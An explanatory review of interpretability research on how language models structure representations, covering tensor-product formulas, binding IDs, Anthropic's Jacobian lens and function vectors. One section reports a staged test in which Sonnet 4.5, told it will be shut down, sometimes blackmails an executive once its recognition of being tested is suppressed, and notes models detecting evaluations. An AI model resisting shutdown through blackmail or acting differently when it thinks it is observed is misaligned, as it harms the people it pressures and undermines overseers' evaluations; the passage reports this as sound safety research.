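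When each role combined the position from the left with the position from the right, the decoder was at least 99.98% accurate in every copy. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, while counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense for a task that starts with the last letter. Giving all letters the same role failed. The two-way scheme also worked for three other types of network and two other tasks that depend on order, averaging at least 97.3% accuracy in every combination. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, even giving all letters the same role produced a fairly good approximation.

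Training the formula to match the network could let it succeed just by being flexible, but McCoy and colleagues argue that the formula is very rigid. If roles count from the left, for example, taking the encoding of Q M Z, subtracting that of Q S and adding that of V S must give the encoding of V M Z, whatever values training finds. Extra parameters also don't make up for a poor role scheme. The two-way scheme, with only 21 roles, did better in every case than the scheme based on neighbouring letters, which has 729.

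These are good reasons to think the formula captures something real about the network, but they don't show which roles the network uses, since a scheme that makes more distinctions than the network does can also fit well. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit because they want to establish that networks have this kind of structure rather than identify the exact version.

### Whole sentences at the full stop

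A language model has a hidden state for each token at each layer, rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues began with the hidden state at the full stop, the first token that can draw on the entire sentence. They used seven models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from the full stop's hidden state alone. It always succeeded with simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". It typically reproduced lists of three to five nouns word for word more than 85% of the time, and complex sentences more than half the time. The formula's vectors worked well in place of the real hidden states for all three kinds of text. For complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar, even when the transformer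 had to write out a grammatical analysis.

For complex sentences, the transformer often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real hidden states it had been trained on. For the middle layer of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the real hidden states. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real hidden states follow the formula with some noise, which the formula's vectors leave out.

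These results show that the structure can be decoded. A newly trained network did the decoding, so the results do not show whether the language models themselves use what is stored at the full stop.

### Replacing GPT-OSS's encoding of a question

McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b generate answers to six kinds of short task: sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (active to passive, past to present, and statement to question). In the code task, the prompt defines two functions and two lists, then applies one function to one list. For example, if the function "change" puts a Q at the front of a list and y is the list S, M, V, then change(y) gives Q, S, M, V. The model has to track which definition belongs to each name. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passive sentences, and more than 96%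 on each of the other tasks.

The researchers fitted the formula separately for each task and each of the model's 25 layers. They then replaced the hidden states for the part of the prompt that differed between questions with the formula's encoding, and left those for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS still computed the hidden states for its own reply, so it had to work out the answer from that encoding. With the best role scheme, its accuracy stayed within 2.36% of normal on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

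Under this scheme, each hidden state encodes its own token and the earlier tokens of the question, and accuracy was lower when the formula included only its own token. The roles are specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the subject" or "second letter in list x", but roles based on word order alone did nearly as well in the language tasks.

The test counts correct answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS makes the same mistakes with the formula as without it. If the mistakes were known to be the same, researchers could check, for example, whether the model gets a syllogism wrong because it has assigned a noun to the wrong premise. The news site Techno-Science reports that the researchers now want to find out whether the method can help explain errors.

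### Changing one element or moving it

Because the formula adds up its pairs, an experimenter can, for example, turn the encoding of Q M Z into that of Q M U by subtracting the vector for "Z in third place" and adding the one for "U in third place". This is a form of steering that takes its vectors from the fitted formula.

In one example, GPT-OSS receives −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. If the researchers replace its internal representation of the 3 with that of an 8, the model should answer −34. Edits of this type produced the predicted answer 97.8% of the time. The researchers also changed which noun an adjective described. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the representation of "polite" as a description of the tourists and added the representation of "polite" as a description of the economists. The model should then respond as if it had read "The polite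 economists stopped the tourists".

| Edit inside GPT-OSS | Task | Replies that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a list | Code | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | Code | 95% |
| Move a letter to the other list | Code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to another noun | Past to present | 98.0% |
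| Move a relative clause to another noun | Past to present | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase to another noun | Past to present | 89.2% |

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Moving a relative clause sometimes required the model to change a verb in its reply from singular to plural so that it agreed with the new noun.

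Moving an element is stronger evidence of structure than replacing one. To turn a 3 into an 8, the researchers edited every layer, including the first, where the model has only looked up the token's vector. This is close to changing the prompt. Moving "polite" can't work this way, because the word stays in the same place in the text.

The researchers found the same difference when they edited only the target word's hidden states and left later tokens unchanged. Replacements still worked almost as well, but moves worked much less often. So GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word and information about structure across several tokens. One likely reason moves worked less often is that the hidden state for "tourists" already contains the information that the tourists are polite, and editing "polite" alone doesn't remove it.

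McCoy and colleagues also tested whether edits that move an adjective only change its place in the word order. They used pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. For sentences with prepositional phrases, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the intended sentence and at most 7% on the other. For relative clauses, edits worked on the other sentence up to 61% of the time, so word order seems to play some part there.

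The edits are good evidence that the information is structured and that GPT-OSS uses it, because changing one part usually changed the reply as predicted and left the rest correct. But they don't test flexible use, because the researchers fitted the formula to each task separately and never checked whether the model could use an encoding formed for one task in another.

### Combinations missing from the formula's training

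The edits could also have succeeded if GPT-OSS had an unrelated code for every combination, such as "spy as subject", because the formula has enough parameters to fit each code separately. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the formula. In the letter experiments, for example, they excluded lists with C in third place, although the network had been trained on such lists. If the network builds its code for "C in third place" from one code for C and another for third place, the formula should predict the combined code from other examples.

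If the codes are unrelated, the formula can only put the familiar letters in place and place the others at random. With three unfamiliar pairs there are six possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. The researchers checked this reasoning on two encoders they had built. The formula fitted both well on familiar pairs, but it handled unfamiliar ones only when the encoder combined fillers with roles.

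The formula did better than this guessing strategy for almost all the small networks, for the full stops of all seven language models, and for all six of GPT-OSS's tasks except arithmetic. On the examples used to tune the method, with two unfamiliar pairs in each, accuracy was 43% in arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%, and at least 94% in the other five tasks. McCoy and colleagues say that noise could explain such failures. But for now, the successful edits to sums are not evidence that GPT-OSS encodes a number the same way wherever it occurs.

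Many studies have found that networks don't cope well with familiar words in new positions, though one might expect them to if they combine words and positions so systematically. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic codes only for combinations in the training data. Their own test is compatible with this, because the missing pairs, though new to the formula, had been in the network's training data.

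### Labels that link a name to its attribute

Binding may not require tensor products. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model adds matching labels, called binding IDs, to its hidden states for Alice and France, and a different pair of matching labels to its hidden states for Bob and Thailand. On this account, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose label matches his.

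They tested this in LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. They estimated the difference between the labels for the first and second countries by averaging over many texts. They then added that difference to the first country's hidden states and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now linked Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's labels as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and random vectors had almost no effect.

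When Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's positional information so that the two names traded places, its answers hardly changed, so the labels don't simply record where a word is in the text. They found such labels in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families. Labels from one task also worked in others, but one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

These labels are added to the word vectors, but they avoid the problem that "cats chase dogs" poses for plain addition because each label stays in the hidden state of its own token. If the model summed the labelled vectors for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand, swapping the two countries would not change the total. Labels can therefore link elements held in separate hidden states, but a single hidden state that encodes a whole sentence needs a code that depends on which elements are paired, such as a tensor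 product.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models find the right element in longer lists. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then has to answer what Tim loves. It could use the pair's place in the list (fourth), the name in the question (Tim), or a direct pointer to the answer (tea). Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

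To tell them apart, they patched in the last token's hidden state from a second prompt, in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about her. If that hidden state carries a place in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries a name, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it carries a direct pointer, the answer should be "pie".

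The models used a mixture of all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms played a larger part. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their combined account of the three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

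This mainly explains how models retrieve information, while McCoy and colleagues describe how models store it, so both could be correct. But their noun lists had at most five items, too few to show whether their formula would still fit where retrieval by position becomes unreliable. Stories in which objects move add another difficulty, because the model has to replace old bindings with new ones.

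### One explanation for several methods

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that tensor products explain why several other research methods work. One such method is solving analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. In networks that process lists of numbers, the encoding of 2 1 7, minus that of 3 1 0, plus that of 3 5 0, is close to that of 2 5 7. The tensor product formula predicts this because every pairing of a number with a position cancels except 2 in first place, 5 in second and 7 in third.

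They also used the fitted formula to calculate the weights of linear probes, and these probes were largely as accurate as ordinary trained ones. They did the same for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. For activation patching, they gave models text such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and calculated the change that would make the subject "linguist" instead of "actor". In three language models, the effects of these calculated patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher with those of ordinary patches.

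So if hidden states are tensor products, these methods should work. But the methods' success doesn't show that hidden states are tensor products, because some of the methods would also work with other kinds of code. For example, the terms in the number analogy cancel in the same way if every combination of number and position has its own unrelated vector. Unfamiliar combinations are a better test, and Zhang and McCoy report that their formula could also handle those in an exploratory experiment. But their inputs were very uniform, consisting of six-number sequences and sentences with a single grammatical pattern.

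### How exact and how general the structure is

Cognitive scientists have long argued about whether neural networks make symbols unnecessary or can succeed only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues take the middle position Smolensky proposed in 1988, that networks come close to symbolic structure without matching it exactly. They cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits to GPT-OSS as evidence. This success rate suggests that the structure is there, but the failures may occur because GPT-OSS follows it only approximately, or because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly.

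McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate tensor products. Several other proposed ways of encoding structure in vectors are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses. Nor does it show how the network produces these encodings.

McCoy and colleagues used only tasks that a short computer program could solve perfectly, so they could specify the fillers and roles in advance. In ordinary questions, it is often unclear what the elements are or how many roles there should be. An earlier version of DISCOVER could find roles by itself in a small network, but they have not yet applied that version to a large language model.

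## The unstated middle step of a two-step question

McCoy and colleagues replaced or moved words and numbers that were in the prompt, but some questions depend on something the prompt leaves out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person works out that the animal is a spider and then recalls how many legs spiders have. "Spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, so if an experimenter finds a representation of it in a model's hidden states, the model must have supplied it. If replacing that representation with one of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, the model was using it.

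The right answer alone wouldn't show that a model had identified the animal, because "legs", "webs" and "eight" often occur together in texts about spiders. A model could learn to go straight from the first two words to the third.

### Earlier studies of two-step facts

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated middle step is Stevie Wonder. It found substantial evidence that the models identified the singer internally. The evidence that they then used his identity to find his mother was weaker and varied a lot with the type of fact.

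*Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation for some of the failures. Models typically identified the middle step in early layers and began the second step in later ones. If a model identifies the singer too late, it has already passed the layers that could look up the next fact. Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance at the second step. For up to 66% of wrong answers, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

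Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" (Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, March 2025). They found internal features that stand for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine a memorised link with the two-step route.

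### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic has since developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that can reveal a middle step without a probe trained to find it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The method starts from a small nudge. If an experimenter slightly changes one number in a token's hidden state, the later layers carry the change forward, and the final hidden states of that token and of later tokens change too. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. It records how much each number in the final hidden state changes for a small change in each number at the earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 passages of general text, each 128 tokens long:

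Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)], for all t′ ≥ t

Here hₗ(t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, h_final(t′) is the final hidden state at the same or a later position, and E is the average over positions and passages. This gives one matrix per layer, which is the same for every prompt.

To read a hidden state, the lens skips all the remaining layers and puts this matrix in their place:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(Wᵤ norm(Jₗ hₗ))

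Multiplying the hidden state by Jₗ estimates what it contributes to the final hidden states. The remaining operations are the model's usual last step. Norm rescales the vector, Wᵤ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model say.

Averaging over texts separates a concept from the model's use of it in any one text. Suppose a nudge in a certain direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every text. In a question about legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 3, but in two other texts it has no effect on "8". From the question about legs alone, the direction would seem to stand for "8". Over the three texts, the average increase is 2 for "spider" and 1 for "8", so the lens lists "spider" first.

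The logit lens, an older tool, applies the model's last step directly to an intermediate hidden state, as if Jₗ changed nothing. The tuned lens, also older, adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's eventual output. On a question whose middle step was "Mars" and whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments in the earlier of these layers. The tuned lens gave "red" throughout, missing the middle step, because it was trained to predict the output.

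### The J-space and the swap

Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector, a direction in the space of hidden states. There are more tokens than numbers in a hidden state, so some combination of lens vectors can reproduce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to the points that a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added together with weights of zero or more. For example, if a hidden state had two numbers and there were three lens vectors, with a limit of one vector per point, the J-space would be three rays from the origin rather than the whole plane.

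Any hidden state is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in hidden states.

The lens vectors also allow a precise kind of patching. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (4, 1, 7). Swapping the state's "spider" coordinate, 4, with its "ant" coordinate, 1, gives (1, 4, 7). The 7 belongs to neither word and stays the same. Real lens vectors are not at right angles, so the researchers have to solve for the two coordinates, but the swap works the same way. A swap at double strength makes the same change twice, which here gives (−2, 7, 7).

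### Replacing the spider with an ant

In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens lists "spider" among the top words for the question about legs. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" and "ant" at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Random damage to the hidden states could easily cause a wrong answer, but it would be unlikely to produce 6, the number of legs an ant has.

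They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. The middle step can be in a different language from the text. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answers "big" in Chinese, but replacing the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle step with "long" and "longer" makes it answer "long" in Chinese. Swaps also changed the rhyme word the model had planned for a couplet.

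Swapping the middle step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number. If the vector for "spider" worked only because it contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. For 90 two-step questions, they built a direction for the middle step without using the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split this direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder produced it in 28% of cases,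 or 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

Part of this advantage is built into the method, because the lens picks out directions that strongly affect the model's output. But the lens vector for "ant" is constructed only to promote the word "ant", so the step from "ant" to "6" must come from the model's later layers.

### Arithmetic without written steps

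Kudo and colleagues found that models do most of their arithmetic while writing out the steps. When a model writes no steps, the lens can still show the intermediate results. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49 directly. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reaches the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only at the end.

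To check this order, Gurnee and colleagues patched in other values using directions they had obtained without the lens. Replacing 21 redirected the answer only around 71% of the way through the layers, replacing 42 worked around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 give even clearer evidence that the later steps operate on these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 makes the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 makes it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number has different effects in the two places, which suggests that the swap doesn't simply push the model towards certain answers. The lens also lists "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" leads to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

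However, swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The first addition therefore seems to happen outside the J-space, so the lens shows only part of the calculation.

In another experiment, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers. In the last few layers it listed the rest of "crookedly". Without such an instruction, the target of the silent task almost never appeared. The numbers can be decoded, but the experiment can't show that the model uses them, because the model copies the sentence and never has to give the result.

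### One concept in several questions

If a model uses the same code for "France" whichever question it is answering, a single edit to that code should change its answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the code for "France" with the code for "China" while Sonnet 4.5 processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answers for China. This supports a common code, but it doesn't show that there is only one copy, because the researchers made the swap at every token and would have changed every copy that used that code. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that all the answers must come from one shared representation. Its argument assumes that if each question had a separate copy, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

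The larger test was less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and a total of 192 swaps. At normal strength, 76 swaps produced the predicted answer, and at double strength 101 did. The normal-strength results varied by category: 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Month swaps were in between, and animal swaps rarely worked.

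Swaps mostly failed when the original word appeared only weakly in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. The failed swaps of 4 and 17 are consistent with either explanation.

The country results come close to flexible use, since the model uses the same code for a country to answer different questions. But texts about France often mention its capital and language, so the model had plenty of practice with these questions in training. It is harder to use new information from a prompt for a new purpose, as in the invented maps of Lepori and colleagues.

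### Information that some tasks use and others ignore

Gurnee and colleagues compared tasks that depend on the same information. They gave the model passages that never named the language they were written in, then swapped the language's name for another in the hidden states of the question. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
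|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every type of task. The swap changed the answer almost every time when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but had little effect on the other two tasks. However, the swap didn't change the passage's own hidden states, so the model could still have found "Spanish" there when continuing the text. Continuing a passage may therefore still sometimes depend on the J-space.

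A second experiment used the number of characters in a line, which models track to decide where to break lines. While the model was continuing a text with line breaks, it put the breaks at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". So the model can use information that the lens doesn't show, and asking about that information can bring it into the J-space.

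The wording of a question can also affect what the lens shows while the model reads. The researchers put a question before a passage, asking for either the next word or its part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. Adjective-related words did appear, at three points in the same passage, when the question asked for the part of speech. The paper gives similar examples for tense, dialect, tone and other properties. In all of them, the model's next word fitted the property, whether or not the property's name appeared in the lens.

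### What is lost when the J-space is suppressed

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word that the intact model was about to produce, so that the model would not fail only because it couldn't output the answer. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions of the next word in ordinary text changed much less.

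They then tried 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, find answers in a passage, judge whether sentences are grammatical, classify sentiment and pick the odd one out. It fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, simple ciphers, general-knowledge questions and two-step questions.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the results on general-knowledge questions don't fit that interpretation well. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet performance dropped sharply on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Most of the tasks on which performance held up involve choosing among options or finding something in a text, whereas those on which it dropped require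 the model to produce its own answer. That difference may explain the results as well as the division between automatic and flexible processing does.

The results for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fit the account better. Suppression hurt performance much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write a chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps replaces what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

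### How a model classes its situation

The lens sometimes lists words that describe the task as a whole. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted, but "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens as it progressed, though neither word was in the prompt or the reply. This is one example with no intervention, so it shows only that the model's progress can be decoded.

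The lens also lists words that describe how safe or dangerous a situation is. In one example, a user reported that their pain had gone after taking some Tylenol. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the end of the user's message. When it was a standard 1,000 mg, the lens listed "safe" and "safely". In the base model, the lens listed "pain", "now" and "feels" at that point for both doses. Training the model as an assistant seems to have changed what it represents about a question while reading it.

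The strongest evidence that such assessments guide actions comes from a staged safety test. Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds compromising information it could use against the executive. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71% of its normal runs.

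Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments of this kind. With the vectors removed, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and tried to blackmail the executive in 13 of 180, compared with 0 of 180 without the removal. In most runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons, so recognising the test was only one of the things that kept it from acting harmfully.

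The researchers compared this removal only with the intact model. Removing 28 unrelated words would have shown how much of the change came from general disruption. Still, remarks about a test nearly disappeared, which suggests that the removal affected the intended content.

The recognition extends beyond this scenario. The researchers scored Opus 4.6 on how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. When they rewrote the prompts in 11 sets of tests to look more like real use, the average score fell in every set, and the fall was statistically significant in eight.

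### The limits of the lens

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, and a word like "photosynthesis" takes several. When that word was the middle step, the closest the lens came was "phot". For longer words, the researchers instead averaged hidden states from passages where the word was about to come next. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven this way changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this method sometimes gives the final answer instead of the middle step.

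In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may be too far from the output for the lens to read. Some lists from later layers are also impossible to interpret. The method is approximate because it replaces the rest of the network with one average matrix.

The lens has a more basic limitation for studying questions because it treats a hidden state as an unordered collection of concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. To find that out, researchers need methods like those of McCoy and colleagues or Feng and Steinhardt, which test which elements go together.

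### Outside commentary and replication

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think the brain has, a small store of information available to many separate processes. Global workspace theory is about consciousness, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic invited researchers to respond, including Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on consciousness, and published the essays as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

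Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, welcomed the finding as a landmark. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they were especially struck that swaps changed flexible reasoning but did not affect routine tasks. However, they thought the draft they first read did not show that information enters the J-space in the all-or-nothing way the theory requires. They proposed varying the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, to see whether its representation switches on suddenly at some threshold.

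In a related test in the published paper, Gurnee and colleagues made the input ambiguous by blending the input vectors of two country names in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]." In early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was usually close to one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal.

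Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the J-space's apparent capacity of about 25 concepts, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four. They pointed out that several words may describe a single idea. In a later test with lists of unrelated words, about six were present at a time across all the layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Activity in the brain can circulate and sustain itself, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache think the succession of layers, and the model's reading of its own output, may partly make up for this.

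Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's own models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot examine. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, wrote the third commentary, which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released its code, and the website Neuronpedia offers a version of the lens for open-weight models.

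## Tasks given by examples or by instruction

A prompt can state its task directly, as a question about the number of legs on a spider does, or only give examples of it. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model continues with "small", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its prompt without further training.

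A model could do this without representing the task, for example by finding the example most similar to "big" and adapting its answer. Or it could form a representation of the task, something like "give the opposite", and then apply it to the last word. In October 2023, two groups independently published evidence for the second possibility.

### A task stored in one hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model works in two stages. It turns the examples into a vector θ, the task vector, and then computes the answer from θ and the new word x, which they call the query:

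answer = f(x, θ)

An ordinary run can't show whether a hidden state carries the task, because later layers can attend to the examples as well as the query. Hendel and colleagues therefore split the process into two runs. Suppose the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the answer should be "Yellow". In the first run, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and stored the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer. In the second run, they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the stored one. The second run has no examples, and the stored state was computed without "Corn", so if the model still answers "Yellow", the stored state must have supplied the task.

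The experiment covered 18 simple tasks, such as giving the next letter, a plural or a capital city, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the patch, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor patch. Vectors from different examples of the same task were also closer to each other than to vectors from other tasks, so they depended more on the task than on the particular words.

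In another test, the prompt contained examples of one task and the patched vector came from a different one. The model usually performed the vector's task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from the "go → going" task, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the last item of a list being chosen and the vector came from the task of choosing the first, it gave the first item 78% of the time.

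### How to build a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that carry the task. The attention operation in each layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in total. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as opposites, and average each head's output at the last token. Use only prompts that the model answers correctly.
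2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "small" rises. If it goes from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.
4. Average each head's score over all tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the highest averages. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept ten.
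5. Add up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. They attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "short".

The researchers tested each function vector by adding it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

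| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only words that the model got right when given ten proper examples, so GPT-J's 57.5% accuracy with the vector is higher than it would be over all words. On 34 further tasks, with the vector and no examples, accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

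The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x, but it did so 67.7% of the time with the vector for opposites.

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector only makes a certain class of words more likely, such as plural nouns. They converted each vector directly into word probabilities, then built a new vector that matched its top 100 words. For opposites, the new vector's accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that the model needs more layers after the vector is added to carry out the task.

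*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scored heads the same way on 37 tasks. Earlier work had credited in-context learning mainly to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. According to Xiong, Sinha and colleagues' summary in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), the study found that function-vector heads matter more.

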